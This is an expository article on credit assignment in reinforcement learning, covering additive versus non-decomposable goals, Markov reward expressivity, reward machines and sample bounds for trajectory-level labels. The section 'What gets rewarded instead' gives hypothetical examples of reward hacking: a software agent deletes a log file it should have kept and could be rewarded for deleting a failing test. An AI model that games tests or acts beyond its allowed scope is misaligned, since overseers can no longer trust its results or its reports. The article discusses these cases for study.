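# Credit assignment and reward estimation for goals judged only over whole trajectories

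## Goals that can be judged only at the end

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action in a sequence contributed to a later result. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions lead to high scores. This is easy when every action gets its own score, but many goals can be judged only at the end. A chess game ends in a win or a loss, a repaired roof holds through the winter or leaks, and a patient recovers or doesn't. Nobody can tell the result from any single move, nail or pill. The agent ends up with one score and a long record of what it did. Its designers face the related problem of deciding what, if anything, to reward along the way.

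### Minsky's question and Sutton's

Marvin Minsky named the credit assignment problem in 1961. He observed that someone who plays chess or writes a computer program has a definite test of success, but that each success depends on a vast number of internal decisions, and it is unclear how to share the credit among them. One option is to divide it equally, so that each of a million decisions in a won game gets a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this worked only when the decisions were more or less independent, and that machines built that way could not solve much. He preferred to break the goal into subgoals and reinforce each one as the machine reached it, which requires someone to know what the subgoals are.

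Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the problem of temporal credit assignment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes this problem as the difficulty of determining which specific actions are responsible for a received reward. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino uses "temporal" for the question of what one action contributed to the quality of a whole sequence, and "structural" for the question of which member of a team contributed what. This section covers only the temporal problem.

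Sutton also supplied a tool that most later methods borrow in some form. The usual way to learn a prediction was to wait for the outcome and compare it with the forecast. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, compared each forecast with the next one instead. If a chess program puts its chance of winning at 60% before a move and at 35% after the opponent's reply, it can mark down the earlier estimate on the spot, without waiting for checkmate. (The forecasts themselves still have to come from somewhere, and in the end they come from finished games.)

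### The terms

| Term | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) | The full sequence of situations s and actions a from the start of a task to its end |
| Horizon | H | The number of steps in a trajectory |
| Policy | π(s, a) | The rule by which the agent chooses, written as the probability of action a in situation s |
| Outcome label | R(τ) | The single score or verdict that a finished trajectory receives |
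| Step reward | r(s, a) | A number given for one action in one situation |
| Return | G(τ) = r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) | The sum of the step rewards along a trajectory |
| Value | V(s) | The expected final result from situation s if the agent follows its policy |
| Action value | Q(s, a) | The expected final result if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy |
| Advantage | Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) | How much better action a is than the policy's average action in the same situation |

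R and G are easy to confuse. R is what the judge of the finished job hands down. G is what somebody's step rewards happen to add up to. A goal is additive when there are step rewards that make the two equal for every trajectory, and whether such rewards exist is a question about the goal, to be settled before anyone trains anything. (Much of the literature also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ. For tasks with a definite end γ can be 1, which leaves the plain sum above.)

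Value and advantage depend on the policy. A queen sacrifice may have a high advantage for a grandmaster, who knows how to follow it up, and a very negative one for a beginner. This is one reason to be careful with the word "credit". In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers rarely discuss what credit is mathematically, and that the line between credit and a general measure of an action's influence remains unclear. They propose treating the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. In practice, most methods estimate action values or advantages and use those in place of credit.

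### A job in three stages

A small example makes these quantities concrete. A job has three stages, and at each stage the agent picks option A or option B, so H = 3 and there are eight possible trajectories. Write b₁ = 1 if the agent picks B at stage one and b₁ = 0 if it picks A, and likewise b₂ and b₃. The job comes in two versions, which differ only in how the judge scores the finished work:

- additive version: R = 2 + 3b₁ + b₂ − 2b₃
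- all-success version: R = b₁ × b₂ × b₃, which is 1 if the agent picks B at all three stages and 0 otherwise

| Choices at stages one, two, three | Additive score | All-success score |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 2 | 0 |
| A, A, B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A | 3 | 0 |
| A, B, B | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, A | 5 | 0 |
| B, A, B | 3 | 0 |
| B, B, A | 6 | 0 |
| B, B, B | 4 | 1 |

The agent sees only the score of the trajectory it has just finished. The formulas are for the reader.

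Suppose the agent flips a fair coin at every stage. In the additive version the eight scores average 3, so the value at the start is 3. The four trajectories that begin with B average 4.5, and the four that begin with A average 1.5. The advantage of B at stage one is therefore 4.5 − 3 = +1.5, and the advantage of A is −1.5. The difference between these advantages is the 3 in the formula, and it stays the same however the agent behaves later.

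In the all-success version, by contrast, the gap depends on what the agent does at the later stages. Picking A at stage one guarantees a score of 0, while picking B gives an expected score equal to the chance that the agent also picks B at both later stages. B's lead over A is therefore 0.25 for the coin-flipper, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for an agent that picks B nine times in ten at each later stage, and 0.01 for one that picks B one time in ten. The first choice matters 81 times as much for the second agent as for the third, even though the action and the judge are the same. An agent that does badly at stages two and three will get little evidence that stage one matters.

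### Late, lumped together, or not a sum

People often describe a task's reward as "sparse" or "delayed" without distinguishing between at least three difficulties, each of which can occur without the others.

Delay means that the result of an action comes late. Suppose a roofer seals the joint around a chimney and learns only in February whether the seal holds. It is clear which action the result concerns, but by then the roofer has sealed forty more chimneys the same way and may have forgotten how this one went. The weather also affects the result, since a poor seal can survive a mild winter and a good one can fail in a freak storm. For Pignatelli and colleagues, a central problem in credit assignment is telling lucky outcomes from those that good decisions brought about. Other work addresses the forgetting. *SpikeCredit* (2026), for instance, uses a neural network's internal states to preserve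 traces of what happened until the outcome arrives and the learner can infer credit for individual steps.

Aggregation means that many actions share one number. Suppose a student answers twenty exam questions, worth one point each, and is told only the total, 14, that same afternoon. The feedback is prompt and the total is a simple sum, but 38,760 different patterns of right and wrong answers add up to 14, and the student can't tell which one is theirs. Similarly, in the additive version of the three-stage job, the choices A, B, A and B, A, B both score 3, though they differ at every stage.

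The crude way to handle aggregation is to give every step an equal share of the result, which can reinforce bad choices. The coin-flipping agent, for example, scores 3 on average. If it picks B, B, B, it scores 4. Because that is above average, a learner that spreads credit evenly will reinforce all three choices, including the B at stage three, which lowered the score by 2 points. The error averages out over many trajectories, because those with A at stage three score 2 points more on average than those with B. For an additive goal, enough data therefore solves the aggregation problem in principle, though the amount needed can be large.

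The training of language models is the clearest example of how many actions a single reward can now cover. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that browse the web or repair software over 10 to more than 100 turns, and often produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens (word fragments) before a single final reward. In one software-repair set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some widely used training methods give each of those tokens the same credit. In Zhang's example, they penalise a wrong tool call at turn 3 exactly as much as the dozens of correct actions after it.

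Non-decomposability differs from the other difficulties because neither waiting longer nor collecting more data removes it. A goal is non-decomposable when no set of step rewards, defined on the given description of the situation, adds up to the score. For example, when someone packs a bag for a rainy weekend, the first umbrella is useful but a second adds almost nothing, so "pack an umbrella" has no fixed value. This would be true even if the packer learned the score of every possible bag immediately.

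*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies a class of such goals, in which visiting a place earns less if the agent has already visited similar places. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards add up and do not depend on the path taken. These goals break that assumption when the description of the situation records only where the agent is. Adding a list of everywhere the agent has been fixes this, but the number of possible lists grows quickly. With just twenty places, there are more than a million, even ignoring their order. This is why the definition includes the phrase "for the given description of the situation", and the formal limits of step rewards depend on that qualification.

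With the umbrellas, an extra item is worth less because of what came before. The all-success job fails in the opposite way, because B at stage three is worth a full point after two Bs and nothing after any other start. A description that records only the stage number does not distinguish these cases.

Advantages are still well defined for these goals. For the coin-flipper, B at stage one has an advantage of +0.125 in the all-success version, and the agent could estimate this from experience. But no fixed set of rewards for actions holds under every policy. A method can therefore estimate advantages well without producing a reward that its designers could safely give to another agent.

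The right remedy depends on which difficulty a task has. An earlier signal that predicts the result helps with delay. More trajectories, or controlled comparisons that change one step at a time, help with aggregation. For non-decomposability, the options are to describe the situation in more detail or to score the whole trajectory instead of individual steps. Many real tasks need all three kinds of remedy. A course of cancer treatment, for example, runs for months, involves dozens of decisions, and combines drugs whose effects depend on each other.

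### What gets rewarded instead

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Credit assignment matters to alignment because training requires a numerical reward, and a designer who can't reward the real goal step by step must either reward something else or leave the steps unjudged.

Rewarding something other than the goal means choosing a proxy, a measure that is available sooner or is easier to obtain. For example, a chess trainer might reward an agent for capturing pieces. This could lead to reward hacking, in which the agent captures many pieces but still loses games.

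Leaving the steps unjudged has a long history too. *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes two approaches to classifier systems, which are programs built from many small rules. John Holland's original design passed credit from rule to rule, but deciding how to pass it proved very hard. The rival "Pittsburgh style" gave up on local credit and evolved entire sets of rules, judging each set by its overall performance. This avoids having to guess what each rule contributed, but it also lets a useless or harmful rule survive as long as its set performs well.

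The same thing can happen to an agent that repairs software. Suppose the final score is 1 if all the tests pass, and in one run the agent fixes the bug, deletes a log file that it should have left alone, and passes. Training on the outcome alone reinforces the deletion along with the fix. If deleting logs tended to make tests fail, more runs would correct the error, just as they correct the stage-three B in the additive job. But deleting logs has no effect on the tests, so the score can't discourage it, no matter how many runs there are. If the agent had deleted a failing test instead, the score would have rewarded the deletion. Better credit assignment wouldn't correct that either, because the deletion did contribute to the score.

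So a designer can face two different faults. A step may receive the wrong share of a good score, or the score may omit something people care about. Only the first is a credit assignment problem in Minsky's sense. Both faults produce an agent that does things nobody asked for, and its behavior can look the same in either case.

The choice between using a proxy and leaving steps unjudged is harder for some goals than for others. If the score is a sum of step rewards, even though only the total is observed, as in the additive job, then accurate step rewards exist and the remaining work is to find them.

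## Deciding whether the goal is a sum of step rewards

Designers can often find out whether accurate step rewards exist before they train anything, as long as they know how the judge would score a handful of trajectories. The test uses pairs of trajectories that pass through the same situation. Swapping their endings at that point leaves their combined return unchanged under any step rewards, because the two trajectories still contain the same steps between them.

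The test can be applied to the three-stage job, where the description of the situation records only the stage number. In the additive version, (A, B, A) and (B, A, B) score 3 each, or 6 together. Trading their endings after stage one gives (A, A, B) and (B, B, A), which score 0 and 6, still 6 together. In the all-success version, (A, A, A) and (B, B, B) score 1 together, but the same trade gives (A, B, B) and (B, A, A), which score 0 together. The total changes, and one such change is enough to prove that a goal is not additive.

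The converse also holds, provided the situation records how many steps have gone by. If no trade ever changes the total, step rewards exist, and a designer can find them by scoring one reference trajectory and then rescoring it with one step changed at a time. In the additive job, A, A, A scores 2. Switching to B only at stage one gives 5, only at stage two 3, and only at stage three 0, so B is worth +3, +1 and −2 relative to A at the three stages. Those four scores determine all the step rewards, and the other four trajectories can be used to check them. For example, B, B, B should score 2 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 4, and it does. With 20 stages, 21 scores determine the rewards and more than a million trajectories remain, so a designer would check only a sample. If the judge is noisy, each score has to be an average.

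### The smallest goal that fails

Suppose a job has two stages, and the goal is to choose the same option at both. The second situation does not record the first choice. Under any step rewards,

G(A, A) + G(B, B) = r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₁(B) + r₂(B) = G(A, B) + G(B, A).

If a match scores 1 and a mismatch 0, the scores of (A, A) and (B, B) should add up to 2, and those of (A, B) and (B, A) to 0. But step rewards make the two totals equal. Ranking both matches above both mismatches would require the first total to be larger, so no step rewards can even put the four trajectories in the right order.

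Step rewards can still favor one of the matching pairs. Giving one point for each A makes A, A the highest-scoring trajectory, and an agent that learns to pick it meets the goal. But B, B gets the lowest score, even though it meets the goal equally well.

As with the umbrellas, the description leaves out what came before. Camera images can also leave out relevant information. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which presents a model that predicts rewards from images, notes that the model can give identical images the same reward when part of the scene that matters to the task is out of view. Giving the model a memory or access to the whole trajectory would fix this.

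### Three ways to state a task

Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks can be conveyed through Markov rewards, which are step rewards that depend only on the current step and not on what came before. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a reward-maximising agent, Bob, using only Markov rewards. Alice can state her task in three ways, and for each of them there are some tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

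| What Alice specifies | What the rewards must achieve | A task for which no rewards do so |
|---|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | All acceptable policies tie for the highest value at the start | Accept only the two policies that choose a different option in each of two situations |
| A partial ordering of policies | Values at the start follow the ordering | Rank those two policies above the two that repeat an option |
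| A partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length | Returns follow the ordering | Rank A, B and B, A above A, A and B, B |

Each time, the counterexample reverses the same-option goal, so the agent must choose different options. Any rewards that make both mixed policies optimal also make the two repeating policies optimal. A more natural example is the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid, when the agent knows only its coordinates.

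Abel and colleagues also give another type of counterexample, in which Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a situation the agent never reaches. The two policies produce identical behavior, so they earn identical returns.

They then give algorithms that either find suitable rewards or prove that none exist. These work because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, with the expected (discounted) number of visits to each situation and action as the weights. Each of Alice's requirements becomes a linear equation or inequality, which standard software can solve. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure runs as follows:

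1. Work out the expected visits for every acceptable policy, and for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action. (These near misses are enough. Any worse policy can improve one action at a time until it is optimal, and on the way it has to pass through a near miss.)
2. Require all acceptable policies to have equal value, and every near miss to fall short by at least some margin ε.
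3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, those rewards convey the task. If not, no rewards do.

For the same-option goal, the near misses are (A, B) and (B, A). Both must fall at least ε below the shared value of (A, A) and (B, B). Adding the two requirements and using the equation above gives ε ≤ 0, so the procedure reports that no rewards exist.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and of Alice's specification, but the specification can be very large. With ten situations and three actions, there are 59,049 deterministic policies to sort. If the rewards may take only a fixed, finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method.

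In experiments on small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable rewards, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The counterexamples are therefore not isolated cases, but the experiments are weak evidence of how often real goals lack suitable rewards, because people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random.

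### Getting only the best policy right

A designer might reply that only the best policy matters. By that standard the problem disappears, because for any single deterministic policy there is some Markov reward that makes it optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. For the all-success job, giving a point for every B is enough.

Skalse and Abate reject this standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the rewards must also correctly rank the policies that training does find. Suppose one agent in the all-success job always gets exactly two stages right, and another gets all three right half the time and none the other half. With a point per B, the first averages 2 and the second 1.5, so the rewards rank the first agent higher even though it always fails the job and the second succeeds half the time.

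### When preferences reduce to a sum

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent. (Abel and Dabney are among the co-authors.) They start from preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and require four standard conditions from decision theory:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
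- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: a preference for X over Y survives when the same chance of some third outcome Z dilutes both.
- Continuity: given a best, a middling and a worst option, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that these conditions hold exactly when there is a numerical score u for whole histories whose expected value matches the preferences. Nothing yet splits that score into steps. For this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Without discounting it comes to this: a coin toss decides which of two histories happens, someone must add one extra step to the front of one of them, and the designer must not care which one gets it. With discounting, the odds of the gamble change accordingly. The five conditions hold if and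 only if there are rewards r and discount factors γ, both depending only on the current step t, such that for any continuation h

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

With γ = 1 throughout, the right side is the plain sum of step rewards.

The fifth condition turns the trading test into a question you can ask a person. Would you accept a coin toss between (A, A) and (B, B) in exchange for one between (A, B) and (B, A)? Anyone with an additive goal must be indifferent. Someone who wants matching choices prefers the first toss, because it always gives a match and the second never does.

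Bowling and colleagues answer each type of counterexample from Abel and colleagues differently. They argue that preferring one of two policies that never behave differently is not a goal, since goals concern what happens. They accept that the mixed-option task is a goal, but say that it violates the fifth condition and that enlarging the description of the situation resolves this. The first reply seems right, but the second counterexample still stands for any designer who can't change the description. Because the fifth condition is so close to additivity itself, the theorem is more useful for questioning a goal than as evidence that most goals satisfy it. Skalse and Abate add that axioms of this kind are hard to apply in practice.

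The all-success job can be written as a sum of step rewards if γ can vary from step to step. We set γ to 0 after any A and to 1 after any B, and give a reward of 1 for B at stage three. This is equivalent to ending the job at the first failure, so the agent knows nothing has failed so far if the job is still running. However, someone has to be able to detect a failure when it happens.

### Goals that stay out of reach

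Skalse and Abate identify three families of goals that a single Markov reward usually cannot express. They count a goal as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies correctly.

The first is goals with several objectives. A single reward can replace several only if a weighted sum of them can too. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out maximising the worst-performing objective, counting how many objectives pass a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. For example, suppose each of two stages adds a point of either speed or safety, and the score is the lower of the two totals. One point of each scores 1 and two points of the same kind score 0, as in the mixed-option task.

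A sum of single-number step rewards also can't express a strict order of priority. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, analyze "safety first" goals, for which any chance of disaster, however small, outweighs any ordinary gain. Such goals violate continuity. If the penalty for disaster is a million points, an agent will accept a one-in-two-million chance of disaster to gain a single point, since the expected loss is half a point. A larger penalty only reduces the chance of disaster that the agent will accept for that point. They propose a reward of two numbers, in which the second matters only when options tie on the first.

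The next kind of goal is sensitive to risk. Many people would prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curve, such as a logarithm, to the total. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov rewards can produce the curved total, because any that rank all trajectories in the same order as the original rewards have returns that are a straight-line function of the original returns. Their proof covers endless trajectories with a discount factor of at least 0.5. Markov rewards fail here because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already won.

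Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the goal is the total reward's mean minus c times its variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. This second policy scores higher when c is more than 2, but an agent that can't remember the first reward can't follow it.

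The last family is modal goals, which concern what the agent could do and not only what it does. "You should always be able to return to the start" is an example. Suitable rewards exist for any one environment, but no single set works in every environment, because the same action can be reversible in one and irreversible in another. For example, dropping a key down a shaft is reversible if there is a ladder. To write the rewards, the designer would first have to work out every situation from which the agent can return. Much of the research on preventing harmful side effects concerns goals of this type.

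Step rewards are only one way to state a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare eleven ways and rate eight as able to express more than Markov reward. They suggest that much of the appeal of Markov rewards is that they are easy to compute with.

### Putting the history into the situation

The proof for the same-option goal fails if the second situation includes the first choice. "Stage two after A" and "stage two after B" are then different situations, so A, A and B, B no longer share a situation where their endings could be swapped. A reward of 1 point for a matching second choice then represents the goal exactly.

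A reward machine is a systematic way to add such a record. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small set of memory states, with rules that specify which events cause a move between states and what reward to give in each. In the paper's example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee yet" state and moves to "has coffee" when the robot reaches the coffee. If the robot then reaches the office, it earns 1 point and the task ends. Breaking a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward for entering the office can be determined from the robot's location and the memory state together, but not from the location alone.

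The agent now has more situations to learn about, but it can share experience between them. If the robot enters the office without coffee, it also records what would have happened if it had been carrying some, so it starts to learn the way to the office before it has ever found coffee.

Reward machines can't count without an upper bound, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that they can't express goals over infinite sequences, which some logical languages can express. Neither limit matters much for a task with a fixed end.

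When nobody can write the machine down, a program may be able to learn it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a server who is rewarded for serving food only if they have washed their hands and not dirtied them since. Its algorithms compare histories that earned the reward with histories that did not, and infer what the machine must remember. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) learns the machine by running experiments, and suggests that tasks like these may be the norm.

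Many numerical goals can be turned into a sum of step rewards by keeping a running statistic. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in the overall score so far. If a trajectory is judged by its lowest step score and the steps score 4, 2 and 3, the agent keeps track of the lowest score so far and receives rewards of 4, −2 and 0, which add up to the lowest score, 2.

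In tests on a simulated lunar lander with a penalty for its highest speed, agents that remembered their top speed found a better balance between speed and the other landing goals than agents penalised for speed at every step. In finance, agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio (average gain divided by its variability) reached 13.3 on the training years, against 10.5 for agents trained on a step-by-step approximation, but both scored about 0.5 on later test years. Stating the goal exactly made it easier to optimise but didn't help the agents predict the market.

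Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total of past rewards to the situation, which lets their method handle many goals involving risk or constraints. One of their agents could finish games of Pong at various scores the experimenters specified. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) changes how the learning algorithm combines the rewards, for instance by taking their maximum, without changing the rewards or the situation.

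### How fast the situations multiply

Adding memory makes the problem larger, and how much larger depends on how much the agent must remember for the goal. The table shows the number of distinct situations in which an agent must choose, for a job with two options per stage.

| Stages | Stage number only | Plus "has anything failed?" | Plus number of Bs so far | Plus full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
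| 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 39 | 210 | 1,048,575 |
| 64 | 64 | 127 | 2,080 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

Combining several small memories also multiplies the number of situations. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) combines the original situations with a separate machine for each condition on the history, so ten yes-or-no conditions can turn 1,000 situations into 1,024,000.

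Recording the full history in each situation makes any goal with a score for each trajectory additive. The reward is zero until the last step, where it equals R(τ), so the rewards sum to the score. This is a legitimate step reward because the last situation contains everything that came before. But it is just the outcome label assigned to the last step, and it gives no information about the first H − 1 steps. The enlarged description also makes learning harder, because two trajectories that differ in their first choice never share a situation again. In a 20-stage job, an agent that chooses by coin flip reaches any particular final situation about once in 524,288 attempts. If it learns about each situation separately, it can't apply what it learns in one to the others.

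*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a milder example, in which a driver wants a pleasant route within a toll budget. The state includes the money left, and the driver earns a reward only on arrival. This setup specifies the best policy correctly, but according to the paper, the reward may be poor for learning and exploration.

When a language model reads its entire transcript, its state includes the full history, so almost any goal that depends only on the transcript is formally a sum of step rewards. Knowing this doesn't help much. It is more useful to ask whether a short summary of the transcript, such as a list of which tests have passed, would be enough to justify the reward for the next step.

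### A procedure for common goals

To test whether a goal is a sum of step rewards, you can take two trajectories that reach the same situation after very different beginnings and swap their endings. If their combined score changes, the judge needs to remember something about the beginning to score the ending. You can add that information to the situation and repeat the test. If the judge needs to remember everything, it is better to keep the outcome label and score whole trajectories, because step rewards fitted to a sum will be wrong for some trajectories.

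| Goal | What to add to the situation | What to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate results | Nothing | Each step's own result |
| Worst step | The lowest result so far | The first result, then any drop below the lowest so far |
| All stages succeed | Whether any stage has failed | 1 at the end if none has |
| Limited variance | The running total | At the end, a penalty for the squared distance from a fixed target |
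| No lasting side effects | How things stood at the start | At the end, a penalty for each unwanted difference |

The all-success reward is exact but can still be very rare, and an agent may need a great many attempts to learn from it.

The variance entry uses squared distance from a fixed target as a substitute, because variance is a property of a set of runs and no score for single trajectories can equal it. The average squared distance is never smaller than the variance, so keeping it low keeps the variance low too. However, it also penalizes an agent for beating the target, and the designer has to choose that target sensibly.

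Comparing the end state with the start state would catch a side effect such as the log file the software agent deleted while fixing a bug. But the fix is also a lasting change, so someone still has to specify which changes are unwanted. If the requirement is instead that the agent can always undo what it has done, the designer needs more than a record of the past. They need a model of what is reversible in that environment, and they have to work out the rewards again for the next one.

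## Working out how many outcome labels are needed

The 20-stage additive job needed only 21 scores because the designer could choose which trajectories to score and the judge made no errors. A learning system usually has to work with noisy scores for trajectories that someone else recorded or that its own half-trained policy produced. The number of scores it needs depends heavily on how the goal combines the steps and on what the recorded trajectories contain.

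### Each score as an equation

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, treat each scored trajectory as a linear equation. List every pair of situation and action, and count how often the trajectory visits each pair. If d is the list of counts and r is the list of unknown step rewards, then

score = d · r + noise,

where d · r means multiplying each count by its step reward and adding up the results. The three-stage job has six pairs, A and B at each stage. The trajectory B, A, B visits three of them once each, which gives the equation r₁(B) + r₂(A) + r₃(B) = 3.

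No number of such equations will determine all six step rewards, because adding a point to both options at stage one and subtracting it from both at stage two leaves every total the same. The ranking of trajectories also stays the same, so this doesn't matter for choosing actions. Efroni and colleagues use least squares to settle on one solution, picking the step rewards whose totals come closest to the scores.

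Learning from totals is harder mainly because totals are noisier than step rewards. Suppose each step reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Its variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is at most 1/4, while the variance of a total over H steps can reach H/4. A learner given step rewards can compare A with B at stage one without noise from the other stages, but if it is given only totals, every comparison includes the noise of all H steps. It then needs about H times as many trajectories for the same accuracy.

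Efroni and colleagues also study agents that choose their own trajectories. Picking a policy amounts to picking a list of expected counts, and the agent then sees a noisy version of d · r. This is a linear bandit, a standard problem with standard algorithms. One of them picks the policy with the highest estimated total plus a bonus for counts that past trajectories have left uncertain. They measure its regret, which is the agent's total shortfall against the best policy over K trajectories. If there are S situations and A actions and the agent already knows where each action leads, the regret is at most of order

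S × A × H × √K,

ignoring logarithms. In a staged job with two options, S is H and A is 2, so the average shortfall per trajectory is of order H²/√K. Bringing that down to ε points takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories.

Finding the policy with the highest bonus is computationally hard. A faster algorithm draws one plausible set of step rewards at random, follows the best policy for it, and repeats. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of √(SA), or about 6 for a 20-stage job with two options. If the agent must also learn where its actions lead, the bound rises to S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K. Uncertainty about where actions lead doesn't distort the equations, because the algorithm uses the actual visits rather than the expected ones.

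### Covering the steps without covering the trajectories

Often nobody can run new trajectories. A hospital may have only its past patients' records, for example, and if its doctors rarely used some drug, the records contain little evidence about a policy that always uses it. Researchers measure this problem with a coverage number, which compares the policy under evaluation with the policy that produced the data. There are two versions:

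- State-action coverage, C_sa, is the largest value of P(new policy reaches s and takes a at step h) / P(data policy does so), over all steps, situations and actions.
- Trajectory coverage, C_traj, is the largest value of P(new policy produces τ) / P(data policy produces τ), over all trajectories.

Lower values of both are better, and C_sa is never larger than C_traj. Suppose the agent that produced the data flipped a coin at each stage to decide whether to pick B, and the new policy always picks B. The new policy is then twice as likely to pick B at each stage, so C_sa is 2 however long the job is. The coin-flipping agent produces the all-B trajectory with probability 1/2^H over H stages, so C_traj is 2^H, which is 8 for three stages and 1,048,576 for twenty.

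Since an outcome label belongs to a whole trajectory, one might expect C_traj to determine how many labels a learner needs. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that C_sa is enough when the goal is additive. They fit step rewards to n outcome labels by least squares, choosing from a set of M candidate reward functions that includes the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value this assigns to a policy differs from the true value by at most a constant times

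H^(3/2) × √(C_sa × log(M/δ) / n),

if trajectory totals lie between 0 and 1. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories, and doubling the horizon takes eight times as many. A designer can use half the data to fit the step rewards, attach them to the other half, and run any method that expects step rewards. The missing step labels then cost at most a polynomial factor in H.

The reason is that errors in step rewards can't be confined to a single trajectory. Suppose the learner overrates B by 0.1 and underrates A by 0.1 at each of 20 stages. On coin-flip data these errors mostly cancel, and the average squared error in the total is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. On the all-B trajectory they add up to 2, so the squared error is 4, which is 20 times as large but far less than a million times. A model that scored each trajectory separately could be wrong only about all-B, and coin-flip data would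 almost never reveal the mistake.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a general form of this argument, which sharpens a lemma of Jia and colleagues:

(average error in the total under the new policy)² ≤ H × C_sa × (average squared error in the total on the data).

In the example, the right side is 20 × 2 × 0.2 = 8, and the left side is 4.

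The simple recipe fits the step rewards once and then searches for a policy that scores well on them, so it may choose a policy whose rewards are overestimated. Its guarantee therefore needs data that cover every policy the learner might end up with. Ren and Xie's pessimistic algorithm needs data that cover only the best policy. For each policy it considers, it finds step rewards and values that fit the data well but give that policy a low estimated return, and it improves the policy against those estimates. But if the data never include some action that the best policy takes, C_sa is infinite and neither guarantee applies.

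### Exploring with only final scores

An agent that gathers its own data can correct gaps in coverage, provided it explores the right places. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that final scores can be enough for this too. Their measure of difficulty is coverability, C_cov, which is the coverage number of the best dataset anyone could assemble for the task, taking the worst case over the policies the agent might use. For an additive goal with totals between 0 and 1, their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after about

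C_cov × d × H³ / ε²

trajectories, where d reflects how many parameters the agent's models of reward and value have. This is only about H times the known bound for a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards.

In each round, the algorithm looks for step rewards and values that fit the scores so far and predict a high result from the start. It then runs the policy they imply for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, for each h from 1 to H.

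Chen and colleagues give an example in which an agent that fits the step rewards first and then explores with them may never find a good policy. The fitted rewards lead the agent to places where the new scores never reveal the error in those rewards.

### What one number costs

These results give numbers of trajectories that are sufficient, and Ren and Xie also prove how many are necessary. For an additive goal with each step reward between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of C_sa × H⁴/ε² trajectories, up to logarithms. No algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² factor in general, even when C_sa is only 2.

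Their hard case is a chain of H stages with two options at each. The better option has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the worse one (1 − Δ)/2, and the data come from a policy that chooses between them by coin flip. The judge labels a trajectory H with probability equal to its true total reward divided by H, and 0 otherwise. These labels are right on average, but changing one choice shifts the chance of a high label by only Δ/H. Detecting that shift takes about H²/Δ² trajectories. If Δ is about ε/H, mistakes across the chain can lower the total reward by about ε, and the number of trajectories needed becomes about H⁴/ε².

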